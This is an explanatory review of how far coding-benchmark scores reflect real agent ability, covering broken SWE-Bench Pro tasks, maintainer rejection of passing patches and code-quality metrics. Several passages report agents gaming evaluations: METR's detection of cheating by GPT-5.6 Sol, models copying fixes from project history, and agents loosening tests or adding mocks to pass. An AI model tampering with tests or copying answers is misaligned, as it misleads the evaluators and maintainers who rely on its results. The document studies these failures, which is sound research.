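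OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. They identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249, or 34.1%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

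The flaws in SWE-Bench Pro can raise or lower scores. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified one space and the hidden test expected two. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose inadequate testing as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

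The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even the more lenient review found only 72.6% of the tasks sound, so some of the passes in the 80.3% must have been on broken tasks. Those passes could have come from weak tests, a lucky guess at an unstated detail or prior knowledge of the answer.

OpenAI has an interest in how benchmarks rank its models, but Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, has also lost confidence in the benchmark. Epoch AI once described its error rate as relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

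### Passes obtained by exploiting the scoring

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between passes that result from weak tests and passes that result from exploiting the scoring. In the first case, the agent tries to solve the issue but makes a mistake that the tests miss. In the second, it takes a shortcut, such as looking up the developers' fix or tampering with the tests. A copied fix may be good code, but it is no evidence that the agent could fix an unsolved issue, which is what maintainers would want it for.

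METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found how much this can affect a result when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depends heavily on how those attempts count:

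| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It believes, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model's software skills are not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, which is a reason to doubt the highest estimate. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions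 as a result.

Copied fixes have also affected public rankings. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. After the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, at 73. The new benchmark also has different tasks, so the change in ranking doesn't show how common the copying was.

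*SpecBench* (2026) tries to measure how far agents game the tests when they build larger programs. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time, and hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user might. An agent that has implemented the specification should pass both sets, so *SpecBench* uses the gap between the two pass rates to measure gaming. All the leading agents did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests were lower. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. At that rate, a gap of 5 points for a 1,000-line program would become 33 points for a 10,000-line program.

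An agent can produce this gap without gaming the tests. It may build every feature and still fail to make them work together, which becomes harder as a program grows. The result may mean that agents cheat more on larger programs, but it is better evidence that visible tests reveal less about them.

### Correct patches that maintainers refuse

Even a patch that does what the issue asks may be unacceptable to maintainers. An early comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js (about 8 million lines of code) and 3 from hypothesis (about 100,000). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% of its attempts. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original pull request online.

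METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had needed on average. The pull requests might still have saved time, although METR calls its estimates very rough.

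In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent pull requests covering 95 issues. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers saw only patches that had passed the automated scoring, and METR counted those that failed as refusals. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patches. They worked on GitHub as usual, but continuous integration was unavailable for the old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

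METR also had maintainers review 47 of the developers' original fixes to find out how much of the refusal rate came from the reviewers. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept 24 of those patches. Its acceptance rate is 24%, which is 36 points below its resolve rate of 60%. The correction raises the acceptance rate to about 35% and shrinks the gap to about 25 points. The resolve rate stays the same because all the developers' fixes pass the tests.

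The gap across the five models averaged 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. Based on the corrected figures, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. METR also converted both measures into time horizons, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These time horizons are less reliable than METR's usual estimates because the tasks vary less in length.

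The correction is reasonable but imprecise, because it is based on only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some fixes from their own projects. Most of their objections to the developers' work were minor, since they rated about 85% of those fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted any patch above roughly that level as a success, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

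The gap would be smaller if maintainers would have accepted many of the patches that failed the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks. METR's sample is too small to rule out that tests reject valid work on as many as about 19% of issues, and it was not chosen at random. A flawed test also affects that rate only if an agent writes a good patch and the test rejects it.

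Maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't solve the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. How common each reason was varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many more patches had poor quality as their main fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. Because some refusals were for incorrect behaviour, adding the 24-point gap to Wang and colleagues' figure for wrong patches would count some patches twice.

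The gap appeared in all three projects, but it is much less clear whether it is growing. The last column of this table shows how many more points per year the resolve rate gained than the corrected acceptance rate:

| Project | Average gap in points (standard error) | Difference in yearly gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
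| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |

For all three projects combined, the difference in yearly gain between test scores and maintainer acceptance is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and for scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores. If the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence that maintainer acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores.

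Each agent had only one attempt and could not revise its patch after feedback, whereas human developers usually can. The study therefore measures what maintainers would think of a first submission. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

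The changes were also small. The developers' fixes for these tasks averaged about 17 lines, against more than 500 in METR's 2025 comparison. A maintainer can check 17 lines against a project's conventions fairly easily. The maintainers' objections about quality are the only SWE-bench results described here that reflect how much work future changes will take, and the maintainers had to judge that from one short patch at a time.

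## How can an agent make code worse without failing a visible test?

An agent can make a codebase worse without failing a visible test, meaning one it can run while it works, as long as its changes leave the tested behaviour alone. It can do this in at least six ways. In each, the visible tests keep passing until a later change exposes the damage. None requires the agent to exploit the scoring, and human developers do all six as well.

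### New branches in a large function

Suppose an online shop has to start charging Norwegian sales tax, and an agent adds two lines to the function that calculates prices:

```python
def price(order):
    total = sum(line.amount for line in order.lines)
    if order.customer.is_trade:
        total *= 0.9
    if order.coupon:
        total -= order.coupon.value
    # ... eight more conditions ...
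    if order.country == "NO":      # added by the agent
        total *= 1.25
    return total
```

The new branch passes every test because the old tests contain no Norwegian orders and the agent's own test checks just one. But an eleventh independent condition doubles the number of possible combinations, to 2,048. This becomes a problem when someone adds a delivery charge and has to work out whether it belongs before or after the discount, the coupon and the tax. A maintainer would find it hard to object to any one of these branches, because the difficulty comes from having so many.

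Agents and people differ little in how often their individual pull requests make code much more complex. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in popular Python projects, using a complexity score based on the number of decision points in the code. Agents raised the score by 10 or more in 5 of about 12,200 changed files, and people did so in 6 of about 10,100.

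### Logic rewritten instead of reused

An agent that needs to round a price may write its own function without looking for an existing one:

```python
# billing/rounding.py, already in the repository
def round_price(amount):
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)

# reports/summary.py, written by the agent
def to_cents(value):
    return value.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)
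```

The two functions give identical results, so no test of their output can detect the duplication. Later, the company adopts a different rounding rule, a developer updates only `round_price`, and the reports start to differ from the invoices by a cent.

To measure this kind of duplication, Huang and colleagues examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents. They used a model to convert every function into a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar work had similar lists even when their names and syntax differed. They excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed, then compared each remaining new function with all the existing ones. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, with a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

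The difference is statistically significant, but it is hard to say how much duplication it represents. Two functions can be similar for good reasons, and a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match. Averages this low suggest that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. Part of the gap may therefore exist only because agents add functions more often. The result also comes from a single project.

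The same study used a model to label the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Agents' pull requests received a larger share of neutral, joyful and sad comments, while people's received a larger share expressing anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplication builds up unnoticed. The data don't establish this, because the study didn't check whether reviewers reacted differently to the pull requests that duplicated code, and reviewers may just be less inclined to get angry with a bot.

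*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse more directly. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 tasks in established Python libraries. Each task gives the agent five requirements, one at a time, and the agent's code stays in the repository from one to the next. For each requirement, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a reference solution that calls certain existing functions, and the reuse rate is the share of those functions that the agent's solution also calls. The researchers tested eight combinations of model and agent software. Even the strongest missed 24.3% of the reference functions that came from the library and 13.6% of those the agent had written itself, although the requirements listed the agent's own functions and encouraged it to reuse them.

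The study counts a function as rewritten if the agent's new code doesn't call it but calls at least 80% of the functions that function calls. By that measure, 13.8% of tasks contained a rewritten function after the first requirement and 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. A task stays in the count once it has one rewritten function, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the agents' habits got worse. If 13.8% of the remaining tasks had gained a rewritten function at every step, the total would have reached 52%. The study also has no human comparison, and a solution can reuse sensible functions other than those in the reference.

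### Fixes that cover only the code the task exercises

Pan and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a problem in one function but left the rest of the file exposed to it. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, sets three real changes from a project's history as tasks, in order. An agent attempts the later tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own.

The project in this case was parse_crontab, a Python library that reads the schedules of recurring jobs, and the agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its first task was to make the library work in Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers had solved this once for the whole file. The agent changed only the lines in `next()`, the function that the task exercised:

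```python
# Developers: at the top of the file
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    _number_types = (int, float)
    xrange = range

# Agent: inside next() only
if isinstance(now, (int, float)):
    ...
for tt in range(2, to_test):
    ...
```

Both versions passed the hidden tests for this task and the second one. Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` and `_number_types` elsewhere. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, as in `fri-sun`. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, 8 of the 10 tests failed because code unrelated to Sundays raised a `NameError`, Python's error for an undefined name.

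The case is a little unfair to the agent, because the project's developers wrote the later code for a file in which both names existed. If they had been working with the agent's version, they would probably have seen the error as soon as they ran their code and written `range` instead. This is more like merging a branch written against a different version of the file, which happens in large projects. The agent could have fixed the missing names during the third task, but didn't. This is a single case, and across the benchmark Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage in agent-written code that still passed all earlier tests.

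### Errors replaced by silent defaults

Django has a function that locks a file so that two processes don't write to it at the same time. In one benchmark task, an agent's patch handled errors roughly like this:

```python
def lock(f, flags):
    try:
        fcntl.flock(f.fileno(), flags)
        return True
    except OSError:        # project rule: catch only BlockingIOError
        return False
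```

The project's version returns `False` only on a `BlockingIOError`, which means that another process already holds the lock. The agent's version returns `False` on any `OSError`, which also covers other failures, such as a file system that doesn't support locking. Tests that try one free file and one locked file pass with either version. If somebody later moves the files to a network drive that can't lock them, the project's version raises an error that states the problem. The agent's version reports that another process has the file, so a program that waits for its turn will wait forever.

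Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* and report that current agents consistently miss this rule. A different group produced SWE-ABS.

Swallowed errors can also disable the checks that should find them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system built on language models, in which an audit counted only the checks that reported a failure. Checks that crashed were missing from the count, so the audit announced that everything was in order. In a later incident, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. That system's faults are not evidence about coding agents' patches, but changes to input validation and error handling were among the clearest predictors of later failures on agent-written code in Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*

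### Dependencies that cross a module boundary

An agent that needs a customer's address on an invoice might read it straight from the database of the customer module:

```python
# invoicing/printing.py
from customers.storage import _db      # internal to customers

def address_line(customer_id):
    query = "SELECT address FROM customers WHERE id = ?"
    return _db.execute(query, (customer_id,)).fetchone()[0]
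```

The address is correct, so the tests pass. Months later, another team moves addresses into a separate table and updates all the code in the customer module. Invoices then stop printing, although nobody has touched the invoicing code.

An agent can also make code worse by putting it in the wrong place. *ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from VS Code, a code editor whose source is organized in layers. General-purpose functions belong in the lowest layer, but an agent might put a new one for handling file paths in a higher layer, next to the code that needs it. If lower-level code later needs the same function, whoever writes that code has to move the function, copy it or break the layering.

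In a small experiment, *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) told three models to keep database code out of a program's business logic, then asked for a performance improvement that encouraged breaking the rule. Llama 3 8B broke it in four of five runs, Claude 4.5 in one and GPT-5.1 in none. Five runs are too few to separate Claude 4.5 from GPT-5.1, and in a real repository the rule may be unstated. On a larger scale, *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) followed 151 Java repositories and found no evidence that agents had degraded their architecture within six months.

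### Loosened tests and mocks

When a test gets in the way, an agent can change the test. Suppose the test database stores an exchange rate of 1.25:

```python
# Original
def test_convert():
    assert convert(100, "EUR", "USD") == 125

# Loosened
def test_convert():
    assert convert(100, "EUR", "USD") is not None

# With a mock
@patch("billing.get_rate", return_value=1.25)
def test_convert(get_rate):
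    assert convert(100, "EUR", "USD") == 125
```

All three pass today. The loosened test would also accept an answer of 80. The mocked test still checks the multiplication, but it no longer calls the real `get_rate`. If a developer later changes `get_rate` to return the rate together with its date, `convert` will break for every user. The original test would fail after that change, but the mocked test would still pass.

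Some of these edits are justified, for example when the original test was too strict. Hora and Robbes found that agents add mocks in a larger share of their test commits than other developers do, and that agents use less variety in their stand-ins for real components. Other developers often wrote fakes, which are simplified but working versions of a component and so can reveal more mistakes than a mock's fixed answer can. The study identified agents by the traces they leave in commit records, so the comparison group may include commits by agents that left no trace, which could hide part of the difference.

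### Patches that break a project's design constraints

Many of a project's rules, like the one about `BlockingIOError`, exist only in old pull request discussions. Yu and colleagues built the SWE-Shield benchmark to measure how often agents break them.

1. A language model read past review discussions and extracted suggestions about design. It compared versions of the code to determine whether developers had adopted each one.
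2. The model combined suggestions about the same problem into constraints, each with one or more acceptable solutions and the conditions under which they apply. This produced 10,885 constraints.
3. The researchers matched constraints to issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Human annotators checked 2,458 matches and kept 1,787, covering 495 issues in six projects.
4. Three language models compared each agent's patch with each constraint for that issue, and voted on whether the patch satisfied it, violated it or fell outside its scope.

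The study tested seven combinations of agent and model, and between 36% and 43% of each one's patches violated at least one constraint. For all seven, the statistical association between passing the tests and respecting the constraints was negligible.

Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 77% of its SWE-bench Verified issues. On 35% of the issues, its patch passed and satisfied every constraint that applied. On another 42%, its patch passed but either broke a constraint or had none that applied. No constraint applied to 21% of all its patches, so at least 28% of its passing patches must have broken a constraint.

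Human experts agreed with the models' verdicts on 80.8% of a sample of 318 patches, so these rates are approximate. The researchers noticed that some of the developers' own patches break constraints too, but they gave no violation rate for them, so the study can't show whether agents break constraints more often than developers do.

In one Django issue, an agent repeated a developer's earlier mistake. To fix duplicate results from a database, the developer's early patch added a call to `distinct()`. Django's developers merged the patch after it passed the tests, but later reverted it because it handled duplicates incorrectly on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until a new pull request solved it with a different kind of query. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro used `distinct()` too, and its patch passed the benchmark's tests. The example also shows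 that some of these "design constraints" concern current behaviour that the tests don't cover.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) takes a stricter approach by giving each constraint its own executable test. Every task includes two reference repairs. Both fix the fault and pass the functional test, but only one respects the constraint.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these habits. Few have experimental support, and most could apply to people in some form.

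| Proposed cause | Evidence so far | Does it affect human developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of the project | Partly shown | Yes, especially newcomers |
| Limited context, meaning how much text a model can take in at once | Conjecture; agents do read less as a task goes on | Yes, nobody can keep a large codebase in mind |
| Sessions that start without memory | Conjecture, with some evidence against it | To a lesser degree, as people forget or leave |
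| Training rewards based on tests | Conjecture | Not directly, but deadlines can have a similar effect |
| Narrow task wording | Conjecture | Yes |
| Imitation of poor code | Conjecture | Probably, since developers also copy what they find |

The best evidence that agents commit some violations because they don't know the constraints comes from a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, who gave agents the relevant constraints and told them to revise their patches. The violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement could come from having a second attempt, because the experiment had no group that revised without the constraints. Most of the violations remained, so the agents also had trouble applying rules they had been given. All the models except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising.

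Data from working repositories support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after developers started using agents, complexity and code warnings rose most in repositories with little written configuration for the agents. However, teams that write such configuration may be more careful in general. Configuration doesn't seem to prevent duplication, since the density of duplicated lines rose by 31.4% in the repositories with the most elaborate configuration.

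RepoReuse partly supports the idea that agents see too little of the code. Agents read 83.6% of the relevant library code for the first requirement but only 35.4% for the fifth, and they were more likely to reuse functions they had read. The study doesn't show that a limit on context caused the drop. Too little reading also can't explain why agents rewrote their own functions. They read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written earlier in every combination, yet their reuse of those functions fell from 83.9% to 69.1%.

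Each requirement in RepoReuse started a new session, but losing memory of earlier code doesn't seem to explain the agents' results. When Ma and colleagues gave agents the full source of their earlier functions, they did about as well as with no memory at all. A new session also lacks the reasons behind earlier decisions, and restoring those might help more than restoring the code.

Training may not discourage poor code if an agent is rewarded for passing tests, because two passing patches earn the same reward even if one duplicates half a module. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same model with different rewards, which none of these studies did. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that training on human preferences favours code that looks helpful, but this is also a conjecture.

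An agent asked to fix one symptom has little reason to look for others. *ContextCov* attributes misplaced code to this focus on the immediate task, but doesn't test the explanation. Narrow wording can't fully explain the parse_crontab case, where the request was to make the library work in Python 3, not to repair one function. Broad requests also cause problems. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that excessive size was one of the three most common reasons for rejection. It recommends small, self-contained tasks and putting the project's rules in the agent's instructions.

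An agent could imitate poor code during training or while it works. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that signs of poor design in model-written code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggested that models learned them from their training data. The correlation may also arise because some programming problems lead people and models to the same clumsy solutions.

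It is still unclear whether agents copy the habits of the repository they are working in. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran 660 trials of Claude Code on pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in code cleanliness. The pass rate was the same for both. On the cleaner code, the agent used 7–8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and returned to files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools that check code quality. The trials suggest that messy code makes agents less efficient, but they don't show that it leads agents to write messier code.

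## Can code-quality metrics tell improvement from decline?

Code-quality metrics can detect some structural changes that tests miss, but they are weak evidence that a codebase has become easier or harder to change. Many mostly track the amount of code, and an agent can improve a score without making later work easier. Measures of how files depend on each other look more promising, although the evidence for them is only correlational.

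### Five scores for one function

Here are two ways to write the leap-year function. They give the same answer for every year.

```python
# Flat
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0:
        return False
    return True

# Nested
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        if year % 100 == 0:
            if year % 400 != 0:
                return False
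        return True
    return False
```

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, draw the function as a diagram of N steps joined by E arrows:

M = E − N + 2

Cyclomatic complexity equals the number of decision points plus one. Many tools count `and` as a decision, so the flat version has three. Adding its three returns and an exit gives 7 steps, with 9 arrows between them, so its complexity is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. The nested version also has three decisions, so it scores 4 too.

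Cognitive complexity, which SonarSource developed, adds a penalty for nesting. In simplified form:

cognitive complexity = sum over branches and loops of (1 + nesting depth) + number of runs of the same logical operator

The flat version scores 3, with 1 for each of its two `if` statements and 1 for the `and`. The nested version scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Halstead volume treats code as a string of operators (such as `if`, `return` and `%`) and operands (such as `year` and `400`). With T of them in total and D different ones:

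V = T × log₂ D

Both versions have a T of 24. D is 13 for the flat version and 12 for the nested one, which has no `and`. Tools differ on what counts as an operator, so another tool could give different values.

The Maintainability Index combines these measures with the number of lines, L, and higher is better:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L

Tools usually measure duplication as the number of lines in repeated blocks divided by the total number of lines. They ignore very short repeats, such as the two `return False` lines here.

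| Measure | Flat | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Cognitive complexity | 3 | 6 |
| Halstead volume | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Maintainability Index | 117.7 | 115.4 |
| Duplication | 0% | 0% |

The flat version scores better on cognitive complexity and the Maintainability Index, the nested one scores slightly better on Halstead volume, and the two score the same on the other two measures. Renaming `is_leap` to `f` and `year` to `x` would make either version harder to understand without changing any of the scores. A duplication tool would probably also miss `round_price` and `to_cents`, the two rounding functions described earlier, because they are short and use different names.

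The Maintainability Index depends heavily on length. Doubling a function's number of lines lowers its score by 11.2 points even if nothing else changes, about as much as adding 49 decisions, which lower it by 0.23 each.

### Measures of architecture

Architecture measures are calculated from a record of which files use which others, so they can show changes that scores for single functions can't, such as invoicing code starting to read the customer module's database directly.

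The simplest one counts dependency cycles, which are groups of files that all depend on each other, directly or through other files. A change to one file in a cycle may affect every other file in it. Propagation cost applies the same idea to the whole system. For n files:

propagation cost = number of pairs in which one file depends on the other, directly or indirectly ÷ n²

Suppose `invoices` uses `customers`, which uses `storage`, which uses `settings`. If each file counts as depending on itself, a change to `settings` can reach all four files, a change to `storage` three, a change to `customers` two and a change to `invoices` one. That is 10 of 16 possible pairs, so the propagation cost is 62.5%. An agent then adds one line to `settings` that reads a default value from `invoices`. This creates a cycle, so a change to any file can now reach all four, and the propagation cost rises to 100%.

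Some files have to change together even though neither uses the other. The repository's history can reveal such pairs through co-change, the share of changes to one file that also touch another. If 40 of the last 50 changes to `invoices` also touched `storage`, the two are closely linked. Eick and colleagues mapped the telephone switching system this way. But co-change appears only after developers have done the extra work of changing both files. It also misses the changes they forgot to make, such as the update to `to_cents` when the rounding rule changed. It also depends on how changes are grouped into commits. An agent that puts a feature and an unrelated clean-up in one commit makes the files involved look linked.

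### Do the scores predict maintenance effort?

*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) is the most direct test of code-level measures. Code smells are patterns developers regard as signs of poor design, such as a "God Class" that does much of a system's work. Four companies had each built a Java web system from the same requirements, so the systems did the same job with different code. The researchers hired six professional developers to do three maintenance tasks on one system and then repeat them on another. A plug-in recorded how long each developer spent on each file.

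The researchers then tried to explain the time spent on the modified files. Every row in this table also accounts for the developer, the system and whether the round was the developer's first or second.

| Predictors | Variation in time explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|
| None of the file's properties | 15% |
| 12 code smells | 36% |
| File size | 38% |
| 12 code smells and file size | 42% |
| File size and number of changes | 58% |
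| 12 code smells, file size and number of changes | 58% |

File size alone was a slightly better predictor of work than all 12 smells together. Files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none, which explains much of the smells' apparent effect. In the full model, no smell was associated with more work, and one, Refused Bequest (a class that ignores much of what it inherits), was associated with less.

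Controlling for the number of changes could hide a real effect, because developers revise a file more often when bad code leads them to misunderstand it. But even when the researchers controlled only for file size, just one of the 12 smells was linked to more work at the usual 5% level, and with that many tests, a result that weak could easily be chance. The study was also small, with 11 usable combinations of developer and system and at most 27,000 lines per system, so it can't rule out modest effects or effects that appear only in much larger codebases.

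As a rough comparison of whole systems, the same developers averaged 28.4 hours on the largest system, which had the fewest smells per thousand lines, and 11.5 hours on the smallest. In *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) had measured these four systems using the Maintainability Index, several structural measures and two smells. The metrics gave conflicting results, and only size and low cohesion (classes whose parts have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with more effort.

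Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues found in *Revisiting the debate* that metrics divided by the number of lines still correlate with size, some positively and some negatively. Cyclomatic complexity per line tends to be higher in short functions, partly because every function starts at 1. A two-line function with no decisions scores 0.5 per line, while a 100-line function with 19 decisions scores 0.2. Using a regression to remove the effect of size worked better, so the metrics may still contain some useful information.

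This matters for judging agents because they often add code. If an agent's version of a feature is longer, most of these scores will be worse, and the comparison may show little more than a line count would. Extra length is a drawback, but it is also the easiest thing to measure directly.

The meaning of a score also depends on the project. *How Does Context Affect The Distribution Of Software Maintainability Metrics* (2013) found that programming language affected the typical values of 35 of the 39 metrics it examined. It recommends comparing a system only with similar ones, and divides systems into 13 groups by language, application domain and number of changes. By this reasoning, a repository that moves from Zig to Rust, as Bun did, could get different scores without becoming easier or harder to maintain.

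Even within one project, one file can matter much more than another with the same score. In an industrial study, *Technical Debt Friction for Maintenance Prioritization* (2026), practitioners judged flagged files by their role in the architecture, whether the product was in maintenance mode and what work was under way. Such context matters because a tangled file that nobody will edit again adds almost no work to future changes.

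*Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016), a review, is more favourable to metrics. It describes strong relationships between complexity and maintenance effort, bugs and the difficulty of bringing in new developers. Those relationships could help find troublesome code even if size explains most of them, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular patch improved the code. For agent-written code, static metrics have also not predicted which later tasks would fail.

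### Architectural complexity at Google

Google found that the cyclomatic and cognitive complexity of individual files did not match developers' views of technical debt or code quality, and it makes little use of either metric. Cai, He and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, therefore studied dependencies between files in 1,252 of the company's C++ and Java projects (*Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, 2025).

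They measured propagation cost, dependency cycles, misuse of inheritance and decoupling level, which is higher when a system has many small, independent modules. They gauged maintenance burden by the share of work that went into new features rather than bug fixes. If developers write 700 lines for features and 300 for bug fixes, the share is 70%. They calculated it from the number of changes, the lines of code and the time developers spent coding. They also used 7,200 answers to a survey question about how much technical debt or overly complicated code had hindered the developer's work.

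In projects with higher propagation cost and more structural problems, a larger share of lines went to bug fixes. Developers who did more feature work also felt less hindered by complexity. This agreement among code structure, work records and developers' opinions is the best support here for any automatic measure of maintainability, and it comes from a large sample of commercial code.

The study doesn't show that untangling the dependencies would free up time for features. A mature product may have years of accumulated dependencies, many users reporting bugs and few features left to build, and the study did not follow projects over time to separate the effect of maturity from that of the dependencies. About three quarters of changes were linked to an issue, and only 60% of those counted as a feature or a bug, so the measure covers less than half of all changes. The findings also concern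 human developers, and an agent may struggle with different structures.

### Code Health and the risk that an AI breaks code

CodeScene sells a metric called Code Health, which combines the number and severity of a file's code smells into a score from 1 to 10. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested whether AI models introduce more defects when they edit low-scoring code. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, so they have an interest in a positive result.

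The study used 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, each with 60 to 120 lines of code. About half scored 9 or more, which CodeScene calls healthy. Language models had to refactor each file, meaning improve its structure without changing its behaviour, and the contest's tests showed if the new version still worked. Each of the five medium-sized models broke healthy files less often:

| Model | Healthy files broken | Other files broken |
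|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (lowest break rate of the five) | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Granite 4.0 (highest break rate of the five) | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The difference was not statistically significant for the two strongest systems, shown in the last two rows. They worked on only 1,000 files, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

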